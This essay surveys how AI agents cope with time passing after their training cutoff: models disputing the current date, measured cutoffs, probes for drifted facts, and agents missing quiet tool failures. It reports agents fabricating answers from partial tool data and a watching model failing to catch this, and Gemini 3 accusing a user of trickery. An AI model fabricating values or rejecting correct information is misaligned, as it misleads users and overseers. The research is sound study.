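Suppose the firm's system prompt states that today is 5 December 2026, and the agent repeats this correctly when asked. The date helps if the agent's reasoning includes something like "my data ends in June, so there may be a newer version." But a request to upgrade pandas doesn't mention the date. If the agent goes straight to a plan, it may ignore the date and write "the latest version is 3.0" out of habits it learned before the cutoff. Asking the agent for the date can't reveal this. A better test would give it the same upgrade with a June date and with a December date in the prompt, and check whether it opens the release notes more often with the December date.

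It is still unclear whether the mismatch causes such errors. A wrong verb after "In 2026 there" could be a harmless grammatical habit. Most of the study's experiments used models with 1 or 7 billion parameters, the largest had 27 billion, and none of them worked as an agent.

The firm could also have the agent write down the current date, its cutoff and the gap between them before it plans. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports this. In its tests, Llama 3.3 70B had to answer as if its knowledge ended in an earlier year. When asked whether an event from that year had ever occurred, it correctly answered no 67% of the time. This rose to 91% when it first restated the cutoff and recalled relevant facts with their dates.

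### Models that reject the correct date

Some models have disputed the date. Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model would not accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trickery, and apologised once it could look up the date.

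In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported asking Nano Banana, a Google image model, for the main events of December 2024. The model replied that this date was in the future. Google gave its training cutoff as June 2025, so the model had placed the present at least six months before the end of its training data.

Putting the date in the system prompt did not solve the problem either. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 had the correct date there but still edited a newsletter as though it came from an imagined future, and treated GPT-5 as made up. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) described similar behaviour in Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had both the date and search results. In its reasoning, the model called news from 2026 "alternate reality or satire" and, for another question, considered whether the system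 clock was wrong. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main harm was wasted time and tokens. A tester who read only the answers would have missed the problem.

A model may treat a prompt dated late 2025 or 2026 as fiction because nearly all its training text about that period was forecast or fiction. The same data would lead a model to continue "In 2026 there" with "will". But people can use a finished model only after its training data ends, so a model should expect a date some months past its cutoff.

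Two complaints on Google's developer forum suggest how mistaking the current date could damage an agent's work. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user had a Gemini coding agent add reference links to a website. None of the links worked, and the agent explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a model treated the 2026 date on a log as evidence of a bug. An agent that did this at the mail-order firm might change the correct dates on recent orders to wrong ones. These are single cases, and the agent's explanation for the broken links may have been a guess.

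None of these accounts gives a rate, and none covers Gemini 4 or the newest Claude models. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four of its latest models, so the correct date is now at least five months past that cutoff. Claude Opus 5 has a May 2026 cutoff, and its system prompt includes a notice about export controls that suspended access to two Anthropic models that June (quoted in Willison, 2026). The prompt says that the model knows of these events "only from this notice" and asks it to search for newer information where it can. It also tells the model not to deny the events, evidently because Anthropic thought the model might.

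### Why a cutoff is not one date

Even a model that accepts today's date needs to know where its knowledge ends, and developers may give more than one answer. Anthropic publishes both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. Such a gap is unsurprising because people keep writing about an event for years, and they have had little time to write about the last months before a cutoff.

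Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured models' training cutoffs by testing them on questions about the news. They had a language model draw about 8,400 questions from articles published between 2021 and 2025, checked them by hand, and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict beforehand. They told the tested models to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know. The model that had drafted the questions scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the average score suddenly changed. They also asked each model for its own cutoff.

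| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

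Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues call the first drop a partial cutoff and suggest it may mark the end of one phase of training. But 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, have a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same month. Harder questions from that point on, or a change in the web text the companies all use, would explain the pattern better. The December 2024 drop is more convincing evidence of where training data ends, because it is far larger and fits Anthropic's stated cutoff.

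The models often gave cutoff dates that were too early. gpt-oss-120b said September 2021, which was two years too early. That was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so gpt-oss-120b may have learned the date from text by or about older chatbots. Stating an early cutoff doesn't make a model cautious. If gpt-oss-120b had acted on its stated cutoff, it would have declined nearly every question about events after September 2021. It declined only 6% of questions about events before September 2023 and 32% of those about events after, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024.

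Cutoffs also differ by subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two years before its knowledge of news ran out in LLMLagBench. It kept claiming to know the financial facts until early 2023, seven quarters too long. That date is closer to its official cutoff than to the point where its accuracy fell to chance.

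GPT-5's claims of knowledge stopped at the right date, the third quarter of 2024, but it was poor at identifying which earlier facts it knew. It claimed to know 38% of all the facts. On the harder ones, where repeating last month's figure would fail, it picked the right answer 76% of the time. Even among facts it said it didn't know, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% by guessing. Its "I don't know" was therefore weak evidence that a fact was missing from its training data.

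Qian and colleagues also prompted GPT-5 to predict each figure as if it were the end of the previous month. The share of answers stating that the outcome was already known fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. As with the stated and associative years, the date in the prompt changed the model's statements about its knowledge but not the knowledge itself.

A model's training data can also include information from after its official cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a stated cutoff may cover only the main training data, while examples of users' preferences, collected later, add more recent information. They tested GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, by asking for the date in 2023 when Presidents Biden and Xi met. It replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they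 told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November visit in October.

Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as its latest possible cutoff, to ensure that it can't already know the outcomes it has to forecast. The mail-order firm is instead worried about missing a change, so it should use the earliest plausible date. If its agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, it should count from February 2025, not July.

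## Knowing which facts have probably changed

An agent that correctly works out how much time has passed since its training cutoff still doesn't know which facts have changed. Suppose someone at the mail-order firm asks it what it costs to send a 500-gram parcel to France, in two worlds that are identical until the end of June 2026. The postal service raises its rates in August in the first world but not in the second. The agent learned from the same text in both worlds, so it has the same weights, and it reads the same question. A model's output depends only on its weights, its input and the random numbers that help pick each word. Any given answer is therefore equally likely in both worlds, including a confident statement of the old price, which is wrong in the first.

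The activations also depend only on the weights and the input. If those are the same whether or not the fact has changed, a probe can't detect the change either. A larger model or longer reasoning wouldn't help. The agent can estimate how likely a change is, or it can check the current fact, which gives it an input that does depend on whether the fact has changed. A customer's email about "the new rates" would also provide such an input.

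This argument applies only to changes that left no trace in the training data. If the postal service announced the rise in May, the agent may have learned of it.

### Estimating the chance of change

The formula for new pandas versions applies to any fact that changes at random moments. If a fact changes *r* times a year on average, the chance that it survives a short period *d* unchanged is about 1 − *rd*. Multiplying these chances over *t* years gives e^(−*rt*), so the chance of at least one change is

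1 − e^(−*rt*).

An office that changes hands every four years on average has *r* = 0.25. The chance that it has changed hands is 39% after two years and 63% after four. The four-year figure is well short of 100% because random changes sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps.

The agent's memory may also have been wrong to begin with. If *m* is the chance that its answer was right at the cutoff, the chance that it is still right is about

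*p* = *m* e^(−*rt*).

With *m* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.25, *p* falls to 0.59 after two years and 0.36 after four. Under the stakes used earlier, where a failure loses four times what a success gains and nobody is available to help, the agent should answer only when *p* is above 0.8. It should therefore stop relying on its memory of this office after about ten months.

A constant rate is a crude assumption. A president with a fixed four-year term is unlikely to leave in the second year and may well leave after the next election. The rate also varies widely between subjects. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) estimates that half the facts in the fastest-moving fields go out of date in under six months, which corresponds to an *r* of at least 1.4.

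Some researchers use the question itself to predict how quickly its answer will change. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained models to predict how long a fact will stay true, then used the predictions to lower confidence in short-lived facts and decide what to look up. A firm could also ask its agent whether an answer is likely to change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) tested 12 language models, including GPT-4.1, on this yes-or-no question, and a small classifier trained for the task outperformed them all.

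### Why a confident memory can be out of date

Ordinary measures of uncertainty estimate *m* and leave out e^(−*rt*). A model is confident when one answer is much more probable than the alternatives, for instance because its training data repeated that answer thousands of times. A change after the cutoff doesn't lower that confidence. Sampling the model several times doesn't help, because it can give the same outdated answer every time.

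*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters who held various posts in a given year. It compared the entropy of their answers, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated names and 2.93 for names that had never held the post. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the outdated names, and the models gave 31% of the outdated names with more confidence than the median correct answer.

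These figures show that confidence is a weak signal of such changes, though Elbadry and colleagues describe methods based on it as blind to them by construction. If confidence were equally high for outdated and correct answers, 50% of the outdated ones would score above the median correct answer, but only 31% did. The outdated names here also belonged to people who had already left the post before the model's cutoff. Llama 2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as Paris Saint-Germain's coach in 2026. The figures don't cover the purer case of names that were right at the cutoff and became wrong later.

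### A probe for drifted facts

The same researchers trained a probe to recognise drifted facts directly. They wrote 3,511 questions about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year between 2010 and 2026. The questions covered 1,342 facts. The researchers took the names and dates from an April 2026 snapshot of Wikidata, a public database of facts. The probe read the model's activations at the first token of its answer. No fact appeared in both the training and the test questions.

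The paper gives two rules for labels. By its formal definition, a fact has drifted if the answer at the model's cutoff differs from the answer in April 2026. The labelling procedure instead marks a question as drifted if the person who held the position in the year asked about took office after the cutoff. Suppose a team replaced its coach in 2025 and the question is about 2024. The fact has drifted by the definition but not by the procedure. The procedure makes more sense here because the old coach is still the right answer for 2024. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) points out that the changes recorded in Wikidata mix real events with corrections and late entries, so some labels will be wrong.

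A probe could do well on these questions using only the year they mention. If a model was trained until 2022, its answer to a question about 2026 has often drifted, which can't happen for a question about 2015. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the probe only on questions about years at least one year after each cutoff. The table shows how much this lowered the AUROC. It also shows how well a probe trained on the four original kinds of fact did on 14 new kinds, such as titles and media posts.

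| Model (training cutoff) | All years | Later years only | New kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (September 2022) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B (September 2023) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (December 2023) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (June 2024) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B (June 2024) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B (June 2024) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

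Confidence-based methods, including probes that other researchers had designed to detect errors or uncertainty, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57 on the later years. This is probably because the models were also unsure about many facts that hadn't changed. The scores in the table come from layers chosen on the training facts. Reporting the best of all layers makes the results look better, at 0.83 to 0.95.

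Leaving out the early years reduces the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because a post is still more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024. Elbadry and colleagues also removed the markers of time from the test questions without retraining the probe. The average AUROC over five models fell only from 0.92 to 0.88, so the year can't account for most of the probe's performance. But without the year, questions about the same post in 2024 and 2026 are identical, even if it changed hands in between, so a score of 0.88 suggests that the probe mostly ranks facts by how likely they are to have changed at all.

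The paper's title refers to a geometric result, that the probe's direction is nearly at right angles to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. Removing those two directions from the activations changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.001. This is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, and removing random directions had about as little effect.

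### Comparing the probe with the rate estimate

If the probe ranks facts by their chance of change, it should beat the simple formula. Elbadry and colleagues estimated *r* for each fact by dividing the number of changes before the cutoff by the years on record. On questions about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, which made up 92% of the total, the probe's AUROC was 0.905 and the formula's was 0.709. The probe also scored higher within each kind of fact, with 0.93 against 0.79 for heads of government and 0.81 against 0.65 for owners.

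For the other 8%, the formula gives *r* = 0, and therefore no chance of change however long ago the cutoff was. It scores 0.5 on these facts by construction, and the probe scores 0.78. This treats the formula harshly, because an office that hasn't changed hands in ten years can still do so. A common remedy is to blend a fact's own record with the average for its kind. If similar offices change hands every five years, we can add one imaginary change in five imaginary years, which gives

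*r* = (0 + 1) / (10 + 5) = 0.067,

and a 12% chance of change after two years. A formula with this correction, and with fixed terms of office built in, would be a fairer opponent. It would probably narrow the gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

The firm would use such a ranking to decide which answers to check. In a simulation, each method picked 20% of the questions to look up:

| Method for choosing what to check | Outdated answers found |
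|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Variation in meaning between sampled answers | 24% |
| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Rate estimate | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The simulation supplied the right answer to every question that a method picked for checking, so it doesn't account for failed searches or misread pages. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the drift probe, 73.0% with entropy and 71.7% with random choice. These figures imply that the models got about 65% of the answers right without any checks, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that each model answered fewer than a quarter of all 3,511 questions correctly.

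The rate estimate needs no access to activations, so a firm that rents a closed model can use it. It has no data to work from when a fact has not changed before. On those facts, first-token entropy found 44% of the outdated answers and the probe found 48%, so combining the rate estimate with entropy might do nearly as well as the probe. Where a look-up takes little effort, as with the release notes, the firm loses more from the 37% of outdated answers that the probe misses than it saves by skipping look-ups. Selective checking is therefore useful mainly when a check takes a person's time.

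### Whether the models use the signal

The models gave outdated names even when the probe's score was high, which suggests that they store the signal without using it to answer. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between outdated and correct answers about heads of government, then removed that direction as the models answered. None of Llama 2's 300 answers changed, while between 4% and 9% of answers changed in three other models.

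The researchers also strengthened the direction instead. In all five models tested, the outdated name became less likely, and the current holder's name became more likely or stayed about the same. They conclude that the signal is dormant but can affect the answer when amplified.

However, the experiment removed a different direction from the one the probe uses. The cosine between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was between 0.05 and 0.10, so removing one leaves the other almost unchanged. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models use what the probe detects. Removing any single direction would also be inconclusive if the model stored the same information in several places. The outdated answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the models had at most 25 tokens for each reply, which left little room to say that a name might be out of date.

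The strengthening result does not explain how the model could favour the current holder's name if that person took office after the cutoff. Perhaps the successor was already a well-known candidate, or the stated cutoff is too early, as the measurements of cutoff dates showed it can be. In four of the five models, most of the effect came from weakening the outdated name, whose raw score fell by 1.7 to 3.6, while the current holder's rose by 0.7 or less.

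### What the probe could be reading

A model cannot encode random events that happened after its training, but a probe can still reach a high AUROC by separating facts that were likely to change from facts that were not. Suppose half the facts in a test had a 90% chance of changing, the other half had a 10% chance, and a probe could only tell the two groups apart. Given a random pair of one changed and one unchanged fact, the probe would rank the changed one higher with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and tie them with probability 0.18. Its AUROC would be 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90, about the same as the drift probe's.

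Models do carry information that would help to form such groups. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate kinds of fact that change, such as who plays for a team, from kinds that don't, such as where someone was born. On kinds of fact absent from the training data, the probes were right 74% to 89% of the time, against 60% to 64% for a classifier that saw only the words of the sentence templates. This distinction can't fully explain the drift probe's results, because posts and owners can all change, yet the probe still ranks facts within each kind. To do that, it would need finer information, such as how often a particular team sacks its coach.

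Another possibility is that the probe detects how recently the model learned about the person it names. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov (2026) fine-tuned a model on different sets of entities in successive stages. Probes could tell early entities from late ones with about 90% accuracy, apparently without relying on the model's confidence. If ordinary training leaves a similar trace, it might indicate whether a coach had just started or was due to leave. The drift probe's results are broadly consistent with this explanation. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the facts whose holders appear near dates most often in a large public collection of web text, and 0.78 on the facts whose holders do so least often.

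Elbadry and colleagues make the stronger claim that the probe detects what each particular model has learned. They compared pairs of models with different cutoffs, asking both models in each pair identical questions about facts that changed between the two cutoffs. Only the later model could have learned of these changes in training. Across twelve pairs, the earlier model got the higher drift score 97.5% to 99.8% of the time. Since the questions were the same, they conclude that the difference must come from the models.

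But it could also lie in the probes. Each model has its own probe, trained on labels calculated from that model's cutoff. For a post with *r* = 0.25 and a question about the start of 2026, the formula gives a 56% chance of change since Llama 2's cutoff, 3.3 years earlier, and a 33% chance since Qwen 2.5's, 1.6 years earlier. If *r* is the same for both models, the formula gives the model with the earlier cutoff the higher score for every fact. That is a perfect result, and it requires no information from inside either model. Two classifiers, each trained on one model's labels, could do much the same using only the text of the question.

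The questions may also have been too easy because the probes had been trained on some of the same facts. The probes' test questions covered only a fifth of the facts, which would be about 702 questions, but the comparison used 985 for Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Some of the 985 were therefore probably about facts used in training, unless the researchers scored each question with a probe that had not been trained on it. They did this elsewhere but don't report it for this comparison.

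A simple check would be to repeat the comparison with facts that did not change between the two cutoffs. If Llama 2 still got the higher score nearly every time, the original result would be weak evidence of what either model knows. A more demanding check would be to predict Llama 2's drifted facts from Qwen's activations. If that worked equally well, the signal would reflect something about the fact itself rather than Llama 2's knowledge of it.

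Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this second check for correctness in *Masked by Consensus*, training probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer correctly. Their models included Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which Elbadry and colleagues also used. On full test sets, a model's own activations were generally no better for predicting its correctness than the best of the other models'. On the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), the larger models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own when they saw only the question. If drift works similarly, most of the probe's signal would be available to any model that had read about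 the post.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the drift probe or tested it on a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Replication is needed because Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that much of the reported progress in detecting errors from internal states came from flaws in the benchmarks. Stronger models might also recall, while reasoning, that the holder of a post changes often.

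### Changes the model has learned but does not use

The nearest independent test looked for a different fault, in which a model has learned both the old fact and the new one but still answers with the old one. This can happen when the change came before the cutoff. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,746 changes of office-holder in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It excluded cases in which a model could not produce the newer name even with a date in the question. In 4% to 10% of the remaining cases, the model preferred the older name by default and the newer one when given a date. Putting a short date before the question, without changing its wording, brought back the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

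A linear probe could hardly detect such conflicts in new subjects, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66. This shows that a probe for outdated answers can fail on people and organisations it hasn't seen. However, the probe had few examples to learn from, because conflicts made up only 2% to 7% of cases. The result also doesn't refute the drift probe, since a conflict between two stored facts is not the same as a change after training.

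A newer study bears directly on the mail-order firm's work. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and replaced most of its local units, so nearly every postal address changed. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the reform, and at least 20 of them had learned about it. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. The firm's agent could thus have learned that Bình Dương is now part of Ho Chi Minh City and still print "Bình Dương" on the label. Adding a date to the question raised the share of answers with the new province to as much as 100%.

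Phan and Nguyen found that, for most models, a date in the question worked better than the same date in the system prompt. When they tried 80 addresses with today's date in the system prompt and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. With reasoning switched on and the date at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province, though these two set-ups differ in more than the date's position. The firm should therefore write "as of 5 December 2026" into each request about an address, and not rely on the standing instructions. Adding the date will not help with a postal rate that the agent never learned.

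The agent has to search for that, and the results can include old pages along with new ones. Phan and Nguyen gave models one passage from before the reform and one from after it. Small models that didn't know about the reform gave an outdated answer 14% to 30% of the time. Five models that knew about it did so 0% to 5% of the time, though they also differed in size or came from other companies. Researchers disagree about whether models accept corrections more readily for the kinds of facts that change. In *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran two studies that had reached opposite conclusions and found that the answer depends on the data set, the measure and the size of the model.

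## Noticing that tools have changed or failed

Looking up a current fact helps only if the search tool works. The firm's agent also relies on many other tools, such as the postal service's price calculator and pandas. Any of these tools can break or change after the agent's training ends. In a *loud failure*, the tool returns an error message, while in a *quiet failure* it returns a wrong result that looks normal.

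Suppose the price calculator takes a parcel's weight and destination. If the postal service removes the calculator, the agent's next call returns an error. If the postal service renames "weight" to "grams", a strict calculator will reject the old name, but a lenient one may ignore it and quote a price for a weight of zero. Adding an optional parameter, such as insurance, usually breaks nothing. The same call can also have a new effect, for instance if the calculator starts reading the weight in ounces.

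*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists real changes of this last kind. A Python program might store an order's urgency as an enumeration, a fixed list of named values in which HIGH stands for 3. Printing that value used to give "Priority.HIGH", but after an upgrade it gives "3". The program doesn't crash, but if packers look for the word HIGH on the label, they will send urgent parcels by ordinary post. Python's function for adding numbers has also become more accurate, so new totals may not match those in an old ledger.

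Software between the tool and the user can hide the error when the tool fails. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source programs that had to replace an AI model that its provider was retiring. In 14 of 180 such migrations, the program had hidden the error behind an apology, an empty result or some other substitute. One program that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) therefore treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from tool to agent, not of the tool alone.

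Tools change often enough that it matters whether models notice. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the histories of 515 MCP servers, programs that offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

### What agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice such failures. Each of the 24 tasks took several steps in a simulated setting, such as a file system, a travel-booking service or a trading platform. Software between the agent and its tools caused one fault per trial and left all other calls alone. In three of the four kinds of fault, the agent got an error message because the tool had timed out, disappeared or rejected a parameter name. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the software altered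 the result, such as by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a version that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't.

Another language model judged whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem, based on that result and the agent's next message. It was not told whether there had been a fault. Its judgements matched a human's on 86% of the 92 trials that both judged. Kraishan left out 226 of the 1,920 trials because the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault.

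| What happened | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Nothing wrong | 306 | 26.8% |

The three loud faults together averaged 91.3%. The last row matters because an agent can score well just by complaining a lot. These agents would have "noticed" about a quarter of the wrong values even if they couldn't tell them from right ones. Suppose an agent recognises a share *s* of the faults and complains about the rest at its usual rate *b*. The measured rate is then *d* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*, so

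*s* = (*d* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

This gives 88% for loud faults and 44% for quiet ones. A yes-or-no alarm has an AUROC of (1 + *d* − *b*) / 2, which is 0.82 for loud faults and 0.66 for quiet ones.

When faults are rare, most alarms are false. If one result in 100 is silently wrong and these rates carry over, 1,000 results will produce about 6 true alarms and 265 false ones. The firm could repeat a look-up after every alarm, but it couldn't send a developer each time.

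However, no agent could notice every wrong value. If an altered number is consistent with everything else the agent has seen, the agent has no more evidence of the error than it has when a fact changes after its training. The faults that Kraishan describes as noticeable contain a clue, such as a fuel level above the capacity of the tank. Kraishan doesn't report how many altered results contained such a clue, so 58.8% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it seems.

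Given the same task and fault, models that reason at length treated results as problems less often than their siblings did, by 9.3 percentage points. The difference was largest for Qwen3 (16.6 points), smaller for Claude (6.2) and could be due to chance for DeepSeek (4.0). Yet the reasoning models changed their next step more often, by 10.4 points. They may have noticed some faults while reasoning and dealt with them without comment, which this measure counts as a failure to notice. But they recovered from faults no more often than their siblings.

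Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points without reasoning and 2.5 points with it, but both differences could be due to chance, and detection of wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tested only one wording of the instruction on one pair of models. In an earlier experiment (Sun et al., 2024), a short warning did help models spot a faulty tool's mistakes, but those models only had to judge a single result when asked, while Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a task.

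The wrong values seemed to have little effect on the final state of the files, bookings and accounts. After a wrong value, the agent reached the fault-free end state 60.4% of the time. Two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because agents behave differently from run to run, so the difference is within ordinary variation. This comparison does not capture errors that leave the database intact, such as when an agent reads a wrong delivery date and passes it on to a customer.

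### When a tool returns only part of the data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared agents' final answers with the truth to see what reaches the user. Four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with faulty tools. The study classed each answer as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication, where the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

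When the operating system refused access to a file, the agents admitted failure in 78% of runs and fabricated an answer in 15%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they admitted failure in 22% and fabricated an answer in 38%. In one example, the tool returned half the rows, and the agent added those up and reported a company's total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for adding up incomplete data, but the user still gets a wrong total. The 38% is probably too low, because in 101 of the 324 runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing.

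The content of a tool's result seems to mislead agents. When Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the timing of the fault fixed and changed only what the tool returned, agents fabricated 35% of the time with partial data and 16% of the time with a plain refusal. An instruction never to state a value that no tool had returned cut fabrication after refused access from 15% to 6%, but with partial data fabrication went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

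Written reasoning did help these agents. Without it, fabrication rose from 17% to 26% over all faults, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This doesn't contradict Kraishan, who compared models that companies had trained differently. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without written reasoning, and graded the answer rather than whether the agent mentioned a problem.

They also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watch the agents, and added code that checked whether the figures in an answer came from a tool. This cut fabrication from 17% to 11% overall, but only from 38% to 32% when the tool returned partial data. The watching model stepped in only after an error message, and partial data doesn't produce one. The code had a similar problem, since a total calculated from half the rows does come from the tool's output.

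Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found the same weakness in a different set of five agents. On average, the agents passed 37 of 40 scenarios with timeouts, errors, refused access or changed formats, but only 19 of 40 in which the result was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, the agents had to give the current population of India, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three agents presented this figure as current, and the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Unlike some of the failures Kraishan reported, this one was avoidable because the tool's result included the year.

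When tools timed out, retrying raised the weakest agent, which ran on a Llama model, from 3 passes out of 10 to 10. When tools returned out-of-date results, it stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 whatever the researchers tried. Retrying a tool that returns old data, such as an old census, will usually produce the same data again.

### Changes to names and descriptions

Liu and colleagues found that agents performed worse as their tools changed. An agent usually gets the current description of each tool along with its task, so a renamed parameter should cause little trouble. They modified 123 real MCP servers in up to five rounds and had a language model score agents from 1 to 10 on 201 tasks. Between the original tools and the most changed ones, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, and Claude Opus 4.6's only from 7.15 to 6.77.

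This is weak evidence about noticing change. Each run started afresh with the current descriptions, so the agents had no older version to compare them with. They may simply have faced a more complicated set of tools. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions did the most harm, while removing tools or parameters made little difference. In one task, a reworded description of a train-ticket tool suggested getting station codes from another tool first. The agent did so, then searched only between one pair of stations instead of between the two cities, and missed most of the options.

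In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested a remedy for *interface drift*, their term for changes to names, descriptions and the list of tools that don't affect what the tools do. They renamed parameters, left the old names in the examples and added similar-looking tools. A simple program then checked every call by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, against the tool's current definition. If a call didn't match, the program returned the exact errors to the model and had it try again.

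| Accuracy after drift | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Second attempt without feedback | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Check and specific feedback | 81.3% | 80.5% |

The second row comes from separate runs, but the differences are large enough to show that a second attempt alone explains little of the gain. The model got 67 of these tasks right before the drift and wrong after it. The checker flagged 65 of them, and the model repaired 52. The changes had made the model's calls invalid, and the checker gave a clear error message for invalid calls. Including tasks the model had never got right, the checker flagged 136 of 169 wrong calls. The other 33 were valid calls, so comparing them with the tool's definition couldn't show that they were wrong.

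### The same call with a different effect

A call can also be right when the agent writes it but wrong by the time a tool carries it out. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a real example in the MCP server for GitHub, where programmers store each project's code in a repository. An agent can create a repository by giving only its name. The new repository is private by default in version 1.4.0 of the server but public in version 1.3.0.

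Suppose the firm's agent reads the description for version 1.4.0 and correctly leaves out the privacy setting. Before anyone approves the call, an administrator restores version 1.3.0 because of an unrelated bug. Once approved, the call publishes the firm's code. Kim and Kang reproduced this kind of failure with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool whose default changed while the call awaited permission. All 12 waiting calls ran with the new default.

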